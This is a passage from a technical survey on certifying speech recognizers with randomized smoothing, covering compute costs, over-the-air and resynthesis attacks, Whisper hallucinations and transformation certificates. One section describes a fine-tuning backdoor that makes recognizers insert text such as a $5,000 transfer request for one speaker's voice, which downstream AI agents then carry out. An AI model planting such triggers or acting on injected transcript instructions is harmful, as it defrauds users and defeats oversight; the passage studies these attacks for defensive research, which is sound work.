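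With noise training and a vote over 16 attempts at each recording, DeepSpeech2 has a slightly lower WER at σ = 0.01 than the original has without noise. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because the extra training and the vote also affect the result. The WER of a single noisy run is a better measure of the accuracy lost to certification, since that is what the guarantee covers. For DeepSpeech2 with noise training, this WER is 1.3 points higher than the original's at σ = 0.01 and 6.3 points higher at σ = 0.02. For the Transformer, which had no noise training, the increases are 3.4 and 13.3 points even with enhancement.

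The exact noise levels are uncertain. One passage in the paper gives σ as 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0.01 and 0.02. It also gives signal-to-noise ratios of 10–14 dB for the lower level and 7–11 dB for the higher. These differ by 3 dB, but doubling σ should lower the ratio by 6 dB.

Noise training takes much less compute than certification. Olivier and Raj fine-tuned DeepSpeech2 with one pass through 960 hours of speech. Counting the backward passes, this takes about as much compute as transcribing 2,900 hours, while certifying test-clean with 10,000 runs per utterance requires transcribing 54,000 hours.

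Some recognizers can't be retrained, such as those offered only as a paid service. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as the practical way to avoid training an image classifier from scratch. A denoiser cleans each noisy copy before the unchanged classifier receives it, as in Chiang and colleagues' object detector. The paper itself uses parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small part of a network.

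Denoising also helps with transcription, as the enhancement rows in the table show, but it doesn't directly reduce the number of runs. The denoiser also has to suit the noise. Olivier and Raj also tried SEGAN, a neural network for cleaning up speech, but it did worse than the classical filter, probably because it was trained on everyday sounds instead of Gaussian noise. They thought a network trained on Gaussian noise might do better but weren't confident it would beat the filter.

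### Using fewer runs

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use a smaller fixed number of runs. If 92% of noisy transcripts are within the tolerance, the certificate for the ten-second example recording with σ = 0.01 changes with the number of runs as follows.

| Runs | Certified radius | SNR | Time, Parakeet TDT | Time, Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.85σ | 69.1 dB | 0.3 s | 7 s |
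| 1,000 | 1.23σ | 65.8 dB | 3 s | 68 s |
| 10,000 | 1.35σ | 65.0 dB | 29 s | 11 min |
| 100,000 | 1.39σ | 64.8 dB | 5 min | 1.9 hours |

Going from 1,000 runs to 100,000 improves the certificate by only 1 dB. For transcripts, 1,000 runs therefore seem a sensible default.

Results on images are similar. Seferis and colleagues reduced the number of runs from 10,000 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on ImageNet. The average radius fell by 13% to 30%, depending on the collection and noise level. With 100 runs, it fell by 45% to 56%. Their headline figure, a 20% loss for up to 100 times fewer runs, therefore makes sense when starting from 100,000 runs, but not from 10,000.

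#### Stopping early

Certification can also use fewer runs for easy inputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, set the number of runs separately for each image, which made certification more than three times faster but reduced the certified radius by 0.05. That loss is small for image classifiers with an average radius of around 0.5, but it is larger than the entire certified radius in the speech example. A version for speech would have to limit the loss to a percentage of the radius.

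Adaptive methods save less computation when they must keep nearly all of the certified radius. *RRISE* tested two such methods with strict settings on CIFAR-10, and they averaged 5,883 and 7,281 runs out of a possible 10,000.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of smoothing and develops sequential tests, which check the evidence as it comes in. The betting method that gave Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein a 20-fold saving on images is a test of this kind. Its guarantee holds no matter when the tester stops, so the tester can use more runs where an error would be more serious, as they note in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness* (2026). In one such task on CIFAR-10, the average was about 1,450 runs.

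Sequential tests also work for transcripts, because each noisy transcript is either within the tolerance or not. Suppose 92.5% are within it and the goal is to certify a radius of σ. A betting test with the best stake needs about 220 runs on average, which takes 0.65 seconds of GPU time with Parakeet TDT and 15 seconds with Whisper. Certifying the speech of 1,000 people talking continuously would take about 65 GPUs with Parakeet TDT, so live certification is plausible for a fast recognizer.

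The saving depends on trying to prove a radius well below the largest one the recognizer could support. With the same 92.5% probability, proving a radius of 1.35σ takes about 5,800 runs, because the true limit is only 1.44σ. A speech version would also need its own model to predict good bets, and its savings could be quite different from the 20-fold reduction on images.

#### Reusing an earlier certificate

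Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters at lower precision (quantization) or removing the least important ones (pruning). The original model's certificates don't automatically apply to the compressed model. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) avoids certifying the compressed model from scratch by running it on the same noisy copies and counting how often it disagrees with the original. If the original gives the top label with probability at least p, and the two models disagree with probability at most ζ, the compressed model's certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ).

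This saves runs because confirming that a rare event is rare takes fewer of them than estimating a middling probability with the same precision. For 8-bit quantization, the average bound on disagreement was below 1%. Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, which is 4.1 times faster. The gain was much smaller on ImageNet, where the time fell from 53.93 hours to 40.58. With a fifth of the parameters pruned, reuse brought almost no benefit on ImageNet and was sometimes slower than starting again.

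For transcripts, the two recognizers should count as disagreeing only when one transcript is within the tolerance and the other isn't, because counting every difference in wording would produce far more disagreements. If p is 0.911 and ζ is 0.01, the radius falls from 1.35σ to 1.29σ, and about 690 runs without a disagreement are enough to establish that value of ζ. But the method needs an existing certificate for the same recording, so it is useful for re-testing an updated recognizer on a benchmark, not for live speech.

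#### Predicting the result

*RRISE* replaces the 10,000 noisy runs with one pass through a second network. On four image collections, certified accuracy was within 0.84 points of ordinary sampling. Including the computation needed to prepare the training data, the method used less computation than sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 images. The main comparison used a confidence level of 75%, while certificates normally use 99.9%.

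The preparation would take a lot of computing for speech. Running 10,000 noisy copies of all 960 hours of LibriSpeech's training data would take about 2,800 GPU-hours with Parakeet TDT and 66,000 with Whisper. The unlimited number of possible sentences isn't an obstacle in principle, because the second network could then be trained to predict a single number, the share of acceptable transcripts. A bigger problem is that the conformal guarantee requires an attacker's recordings to resemble the calibration data, and they may not.

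Zargarbashi and colleagues require only the clean recordings to resemble the calibration data, and their guarantee then covers every allowed perturbation of those recordings. On ImageNet, their method certified 56% of images using 51 forward passes per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 2,000. Falling back on ordinary smoothing whenever the 51-pass test failed raised the share to 72% but took 829 passes per image.

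The method could work for transcripts, again by asking a yes-or-no question: whether the transcript stays within the tolerance. But the guarantee limits false approvals only on average, to 5% of inputs in that experiment. An attacker who can choose which recordings to perturb could target those on which the low-compute test fails.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reduces sampling by calculating how noise spreads through a network, using a linear approximation of the network around each input. This made certification of image classifiers nearly ten times faster. The method is the hardest of these to apply to transcripts, because letters and words change in jumps. It might work for the frame-by-frame label scores of a CTC model, but the approximation would have to stay accurate under noise more than a hundred times larger than the certified perturbation.

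## Evidence from realistic attacks and everyday errors

A waveform certificate covers one recording plus any added signal whose norm is below a stated limit. In the ten-second example, a certificate from 10,000 runs at σ = 0.01 covers added signals at least 57.5 dB quieter than the speech. Deployed recognizers receive speech that has crossed a room and passed through a microphone and often a codec, sometimes with another voice in the background. The certificates don't cover most of these changes. They hold for whatever model is installed, even if someone has tampered with it.

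### Small to the ear, large in norm

The L2 norm compares two recordings sample by sample, so the measured difference can be large even when the only change is a shift in timing that nobody can hear. When a pure tone of frequency f is delayed by t seconds, the difference between the original and delayed tones has a norm 2 sin(πft) times the tone's own. For a 500 Hz tone and a delay of one sample (1/16,000 of a second), the ratio is 0.196, or an SNR of 14 dB. To stay within the 57.5 dB limit, the delay would have to be under half a microsecond. Sound travels about 0.15 millimetres in that time, so moving the microphone by the thickness of two sheets of paper would exceed the limit.

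| Change to the recording | Norm of the change ÷ norm of the recording | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 0.1 seconds | 1.4 | −3 dB |
| One echo at half the amplitude | 0.5 | 6 dB |
| Delay of one sample (500 Hz tone) | 0.20 | 14 dB |
| Second speaker, 15 dB quieter | 0.18 | 15 dB |
| Volume up by 1 dB | 0.12 | 18 dB |
| Telephone coding, 8 bits per sample | 0.013 | about 38 dB |
| Largest certificate, 10,000 runs | 0.0013 | 57.5 dB |

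The figure for the 0.1-second delay assumes that the speech and its delayed copy are uncorrelated. A real room adds many delayed copies, and far from the speaker these can carry more energy than the direct sound. People barely notice, because the ear merges early echoes with the sound that caused them. Compression codecs such as MP3 put their errors where louder sounds nearby in time or frequency hide them, so the errors can be large and still inaudible.

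A second speaker's voice is an added signal, so a certificate would cover it if it were quiet enough. A voice 15 dB below the main speaker is about 130 times too large for the certificate to cover. Unlike with the other changes, the correct transcript is also unclear, because a recognizer could reasonably transcribe both people.

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes the same mismatch for images. A photograph of a car rotated by 10 degrees still shows a car, but the pixels have changed too much for an L2 certificate to cover.

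### Attacks through the air

An attacker who plays a perturbation through a loudspeaker can't control exactly what reaches the microphone, because the equipment and the room alter the sound. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack that simulates these changes. At every step of the search, it passes the sound through a filter that imitates a loudspeaker, then through a simulated room, then through the same filter again to imitate the microphone. It then adds up the gradients from more than 700 rooms.

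Echoes don't necessarily protect the recognizer. *Imperio* (2019) reports tests in three real rooms of attacks that used no knowledge of the room. The attacks worked best in the lecture room, which had the longest reverberation.

In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) combined real-world tests with a fast simulator to run more than 8 million adversarial evaluations. Accounting for room acoustics raised WER on Whisper and wav2vec by up to 94.5% in relative terms, which would turn a WER of 20% into about 39%. This was the largest increase they found, but it suggests that testing without room acoustics can understate the danger.

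They also propose measuring two signal-to-noise ratios, one for how noticeable the attack is at its source and one for its effect at the victim's microphone. The two can differ a lot because sound in open air gets 6 dB quieter with each doubling of distance. Suppose a person speaks two metres from a device and the attacker's loudspeaker is half a metre from it. A perturbation that is 30 dB quieter than the speech when each is measured a metre from its source is only 18 dB quieter at the microphone.

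A certificate concerns the second figure. Sounds add together in air, so the perturbation is still an added signal when it reaches the microphone, and a certificate for the speech as it arrives, echoes included, can apply to this type of perturbation. But at 18 dB the perturbation is more than 90 times larger than the example's best certificate allows.

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* notes that people can typically hear over-the-air attacks. This limits their use in an occupied room, but not near an unattended device.

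### Resynthesized speech

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, stopped adding signals to the waveform altogether. Their attack uses an encoder E to convert the speech into features, changes the features, and generates new audio with a vocoder V, a network that turns features into sound:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ at most about 10% of ‖E(x)‖.

Here δ is a change to the features, not to the audio samples. The search takes 50 steps to lower the probability that Whisper-small gives the correct transcript. It also penalizes jittery features and high-frequency artifacts. The attacker then uses the same audio on other recognizers without access to them.

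Across the black-box recognizers, WER averaged 26.6 points higher than under the best earlier attack. The table gives WER for Whisper-small on LibriSpeech, with and without defenses.

| Defense | No attack | Best waveform attack | Resynthesis attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Training on attack examples (four versions) | 5.7–5.9% | 30–39% | 67–71% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
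| WaveGuard (audio transformations) | 6.8% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure (cleaning by a generative model) | 6.2% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| PVP (vote across numerical precisions) | 4.8% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

The advantage is largest against models trained on waveform attacks. It is small against WaveGuard, and a waveform attack did better on the undefended model. The resynthesized audio also transferred to other undefended recognizers, with a WER of 53% on Whisper-large and about 40% on two CTC models.

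These comparisons don't show that the attacks were equally noticeable, because they have no common scale for a 10% limit on features and a limit on waveform samples. The features also encode the sounds of speech, so changing them could alter the words that people hear, and the attack succeeds only if listeners still hear the original sentence.

A waveform certificate for the original recording remains valid under this attack, but it doesn't apply to the new audio. A vocoder doesn't reproduce the exact timing of the original sound waves, so its output could lie far outside the certified radius even when δ = 0.

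### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper sometimes outputs sentences when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The model output words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop also counts, all three figures are 100%.

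Published hallucination rates vary with the definition, the sounds and the decoding settings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.88% for the same model on their non-speech test set, and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activations. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3%.

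Zolkepli's explanation is that Whisper's decoder is a language model guided by audio, so it falls back on text common in its training when the audio offers little evidence.

Invented text also appears in transcripts of real speech. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used earnings calls for which human annotators had marked 858 of 3,611 Whisper transcripts (23.8%) as containing it. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Zolkepli, found a rate of about 1%, but they counted only entire invented phrases or sentences, while the earnings-call labels include single inserted words such as "was". In the 2024 study, 38% of the inventions were explicitly harmful, for example because they added violence.

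Whisper's confidence values are little help in finding these errors. A detector built on them had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 23.6%, while detectors that use the decoder's internal states scored above 60%.

None of these errors requires a perturbation, and smoothing can even certify them. If a model transcribes 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of a silent recording as the same subtitle credit, that credit has a certified radius of 2.21σ. In decibels, the certificate would look unusually strong, but only because the recording is so quiet. Ten seconds of room tone with a typical sample amplitude of 0.0005 has a norm of 0.2, so with σ = 0.01 the radius corresponds to an SNR of 19 dB, compared with 61 dB for the same radius on the speech example.

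WER isn't defined for silence, since the correct transcript has no words to divide by. A certificate for silence would have to limit the number of words in the system's output instead.

Training a speech recognition model to output nothing when there is no speech can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that had trained on non-speech audio. It output text for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but recovered only 41.1% of short phrases that someone had spoken, compared with 69.8% for the original model. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on non-speech audio and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to hallucinate. The best version output text for one silent clip in 42 and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

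### Models with a hidden trigger

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, made recognizers that fail for one chosen person. Their attacker has access to the model during fine-tuning but never alters the victim's audio. The attacker first trains the model to tell speakers apart, then trains it to give a chosen output for that person's voice and ordinary transcripts for everyone else.

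The main experiment used two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of cloned speech. On recordings from other sessions, Whisper-medium replaced 90.2% of her transcripts with "I am hacked", and a Parakeet CTC model replaced 97.0%. The false-alarm rates on other speakers were 1.7% and 0%, respectively. Whisper's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Zorz (2026), in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, reports that the backdoor worked between half and two-thirds of the time for four other voices.

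In another test, the tampered model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 96.9% of the target's transcripts. AI agents that received these transcripts made the transfer in a simulated bank in up to 87.5% of cases. A subtler version of the attack added or removed "not" to reverse the speaker's meaning, and it worked about a third of the time.

The attack needs no perturbation when the victim speaks, so it falls within every certified radius. Smoothing works with any base model, including a tampered one. If the model still outputs "I am hacked" on noisy copies, smoothing can give that sentence the largest possible certificate. This is plausible because Krčo and colleagues found that the trigger survived common acoustic degradations.

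A certified test set probably wouldn't reveal the backdoor unless it included the target's voice. The tampered Whisper's word error rate rose only from 3.46% to 4.15% on LibriSpeech. It nearly doubled on FLEURS, another benchmark, from 6.69% to 13.24%, which could prompt a closer look. Fine-tuning on ordinary clean speech removed almost all of the backdoor from Whisper, but Zorz reports that a Qwen audio model kept much of its backdoor.

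Ghitu and Wicker's certificates do address tampered training data. But they depend on a vote among models that the defender trains separately, and an attacker who controls the fine-tuning could corrupt all of those models.

### Certificates for transformations

Smoothing can certify a change such as volume by randomizing the volume instead of the individual samples. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this for any transformation ψ whose parameters add up when one applies it twice:

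ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_(β+γ)(x).

Volume changes add in decibels, so raising the volume by 2 dB and then by 3 dB raises it by 5 dB. The smoothed model returns the most common answer over copies of the audio with random volume changes, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in decibels. The classifier theorem then applies to volume changes. If the top answer has probability at least p, with p above 1/2, no volume change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) decibels can alter it.

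The random noise now has one dimension instead of 160,000, so the certificate can cover much larger changes. Raising the volume by 3 dB changes the waveform by 41% of its norm, an SNR of 7.7 dB. The certificate covers that change but not other perturbations of the same size.

This method has produced a certificate for audio. Fischer and colleagues tested it on 100 one-second clips from Speech Commands with a classifier that got 93 of them right. Certified accuracy was 92% for volume changes up to 1 dB, 89% up to 2 dB, 83% up to 3 dB and 69% up to 4 dB. (The paper also lists these limits as 1.12 to 1.58 dB, but those numbers are the corresponding amplitude factors.)

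The guarantee also requires a limit on rounding error, because saving audio at 16 bits introduces errors that keep volume changes from adding up exactly. The limit held for only about 75% of recordings. Fischer and colleagues calculated this limit for volume changes up to 3 dB, so the 4 dB figure goes beyond what they established. A recognizer that sets every recording to the same volume would resist these changes anyway, apart from rounding and clipping.

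Li and colleagues extended transformation certificates to more kinds of image changes. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with another parameter. Brightness, contrast, blur and shifts qualify, but rotation and scaling don't because they require interpolation, which estimates values between pixels. Certificates for rotation and scaling therefore also need a limit on the interpolation error. For rotations up to 30 degrees, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 30.4%.

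*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) certified combinations of resolvable transformations. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 69% for brightness alone, 49% for shifts alone and 46% for both together, although the combined test covered only half the brightness range. For a combination of shift, blur, brightness and contrast, it was 20%. These experiments, like those in *TSS*, used only images.

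Some audio changes fit this approach. Shifting a recording by a whole number of samples composes exactly, except at the ends. Adding a known voice v at volume a also composes exactly, since x + av + bv = x + (a + b)v, but an attacker could choose a different voice.

Two echoes applied in sequence, however, don't combine into a single echo. If they have strengths a and b and the same delay, the result has an echo of strength a + b and a later one of strength ab. Allowing every possible room response solves this problem, but half a second of reverberation at 16,000 samples a second has 8,000 adjustable numbers, so the problem is no longer low-dimensional. Similarly, compressing audio twice with MP3 is generally not equivalent to compressing it once at another setting. *GSmooth* (2022) also describes earlier smoothing certificates as limited to simple transformations with convenient mathematical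 properties.

The WER threshold would extend the volume certificate to transcripts. Recognizers usually remain accurate under moderate volume changes, so this certificate would probably be one of the easiest to obtain.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, but that input isn't necessarily an attack. If the recording is already an attack, its wrong answer can be certified too, and the nearest input that gets a different answer may get the right one.

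An example from the literature is a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input. It can be certified on every input, but it is useless because its answer never changes. The equivalent in speech recognition is a system that never outputs a word, so its transcript is perfectly stable for every recording.

A small radius doesn't show that a recording is an attack either. Attacked inputs may tend to lie close to a decision boundary and therefore have smaller radii, but Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees this. Mumbled or noisy speech can also have a small radius. Suppose one recording in 10,000 is an attack, every attack has a small radius, and so do 5% of ordinary recordings. Then only about one in 500 recordings with a small radius would be an attack.

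They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where not to search, and recommend sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access. But a white-box attacker can compute the same certificate, and publishing it doesn't invalidate the guarantee inside the radius, so secrecy matters mainly for attacks beyond the radius.

Much of the criticism concerns what people infer from a certificate, but a narrower claim still holds. If the attacker's change was smaller than the radius, the smoothed model gives the same answer it would have given for the original recording. On a test set with correct transcripts, a useless classifier also scores poorly on certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers. Certified accuracy is therefore a sound lower bound on accuracy under the stated threat for the recordings tested.

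Certificates can also identify fragile utterances. Cullen and colleagues accept that radii may help rank risks, but they consider a missing certificate the only reliable information that practitioners can act on. When an utterance fails certification, a transcription service could ask the speaker to repeat it or could send it to a human transcriber. The failure shows that the transcript is unstable under random noise or that the service used too few runs, not that anyone attacked the recording.

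For speech, the main practical weakness is that the certified radius is small. An attacker has little reason to keep a perturbation 57.5 dB below the speech when people stop noticing it at 20 to 30 dB below. The lower bound is valid, but it rules out few of the attacks someone would try.

### A model certificate for one utterance

Park and colleagues recommend that audio studies report what they certified, where the perturbation enters, how they set the volume, the raw radius, its size relative to the signal, and any processing after the noise. A transcript certificate also needs a sentence, a tolerance, and a description of the output it covers. The example below uses the ten-second recording from earlier, with 9,200 of 10,000 noisy transcripts within the tolerance.

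| Field | Entry | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 10 seconds, 160,000 samples, norm 24, as received | The certificate is for this file only. The file may already contain an attack. |
| Recognizer | Name, version, numerical precision and checksum of the parameters | The reader can check which model produced the result, but not whether someone tampered with it before release. |
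| Fixed sentence | "Please send the signed contract to the office before noon and ask the manager to call me back this afternoon" | This is the recognizer's own transcript. No person has confirmed that it is correct. |
| Certified property | WER of at most 10% from the fixed sentence | Up to two word errors count as acceptable, including an added "not". |
| Where the noise enters | Waveform, σ = 0.01 | The radius refers to audio samples, not to features inside the model. |
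| Volume policy | Fixed, with no adjustment for each recording | A change in volume counts as a perturbation. |
| Processing after the noise | Clipping, then conversion to log-mel features | These steps are part of the certified model. Changing them requires a new certificate. |
| Evidence | 9,200 acceptable transcripts in 10,000 runs, 0.001 chance of error | The chance that the procedure issues a false certificate for a recording is at most one in 1,000. |
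| Certified radius | L2 norm of 0.0135 | If the original differs from this file by less than 0.0135, a noisy run on the original is also more likely than not to be acceptable. |
| Relative size | 65 dB below the recording | The perturbation must be far quieter than an ordinary inaudible one. |
| Output covered | One transcript from one noisy run, with probability above one half | The certificate doesn't cover a noise-free run or a ROVER vote, and it doesn't limit the errors in unacceptable transcripts. |
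| Changes not covered | Any change to the waveform with a norm of 0.0135 or more, including most echoes, delays, compression and resynthesis | The transcript may or may not survive these changes. Other tests have to measure that. |
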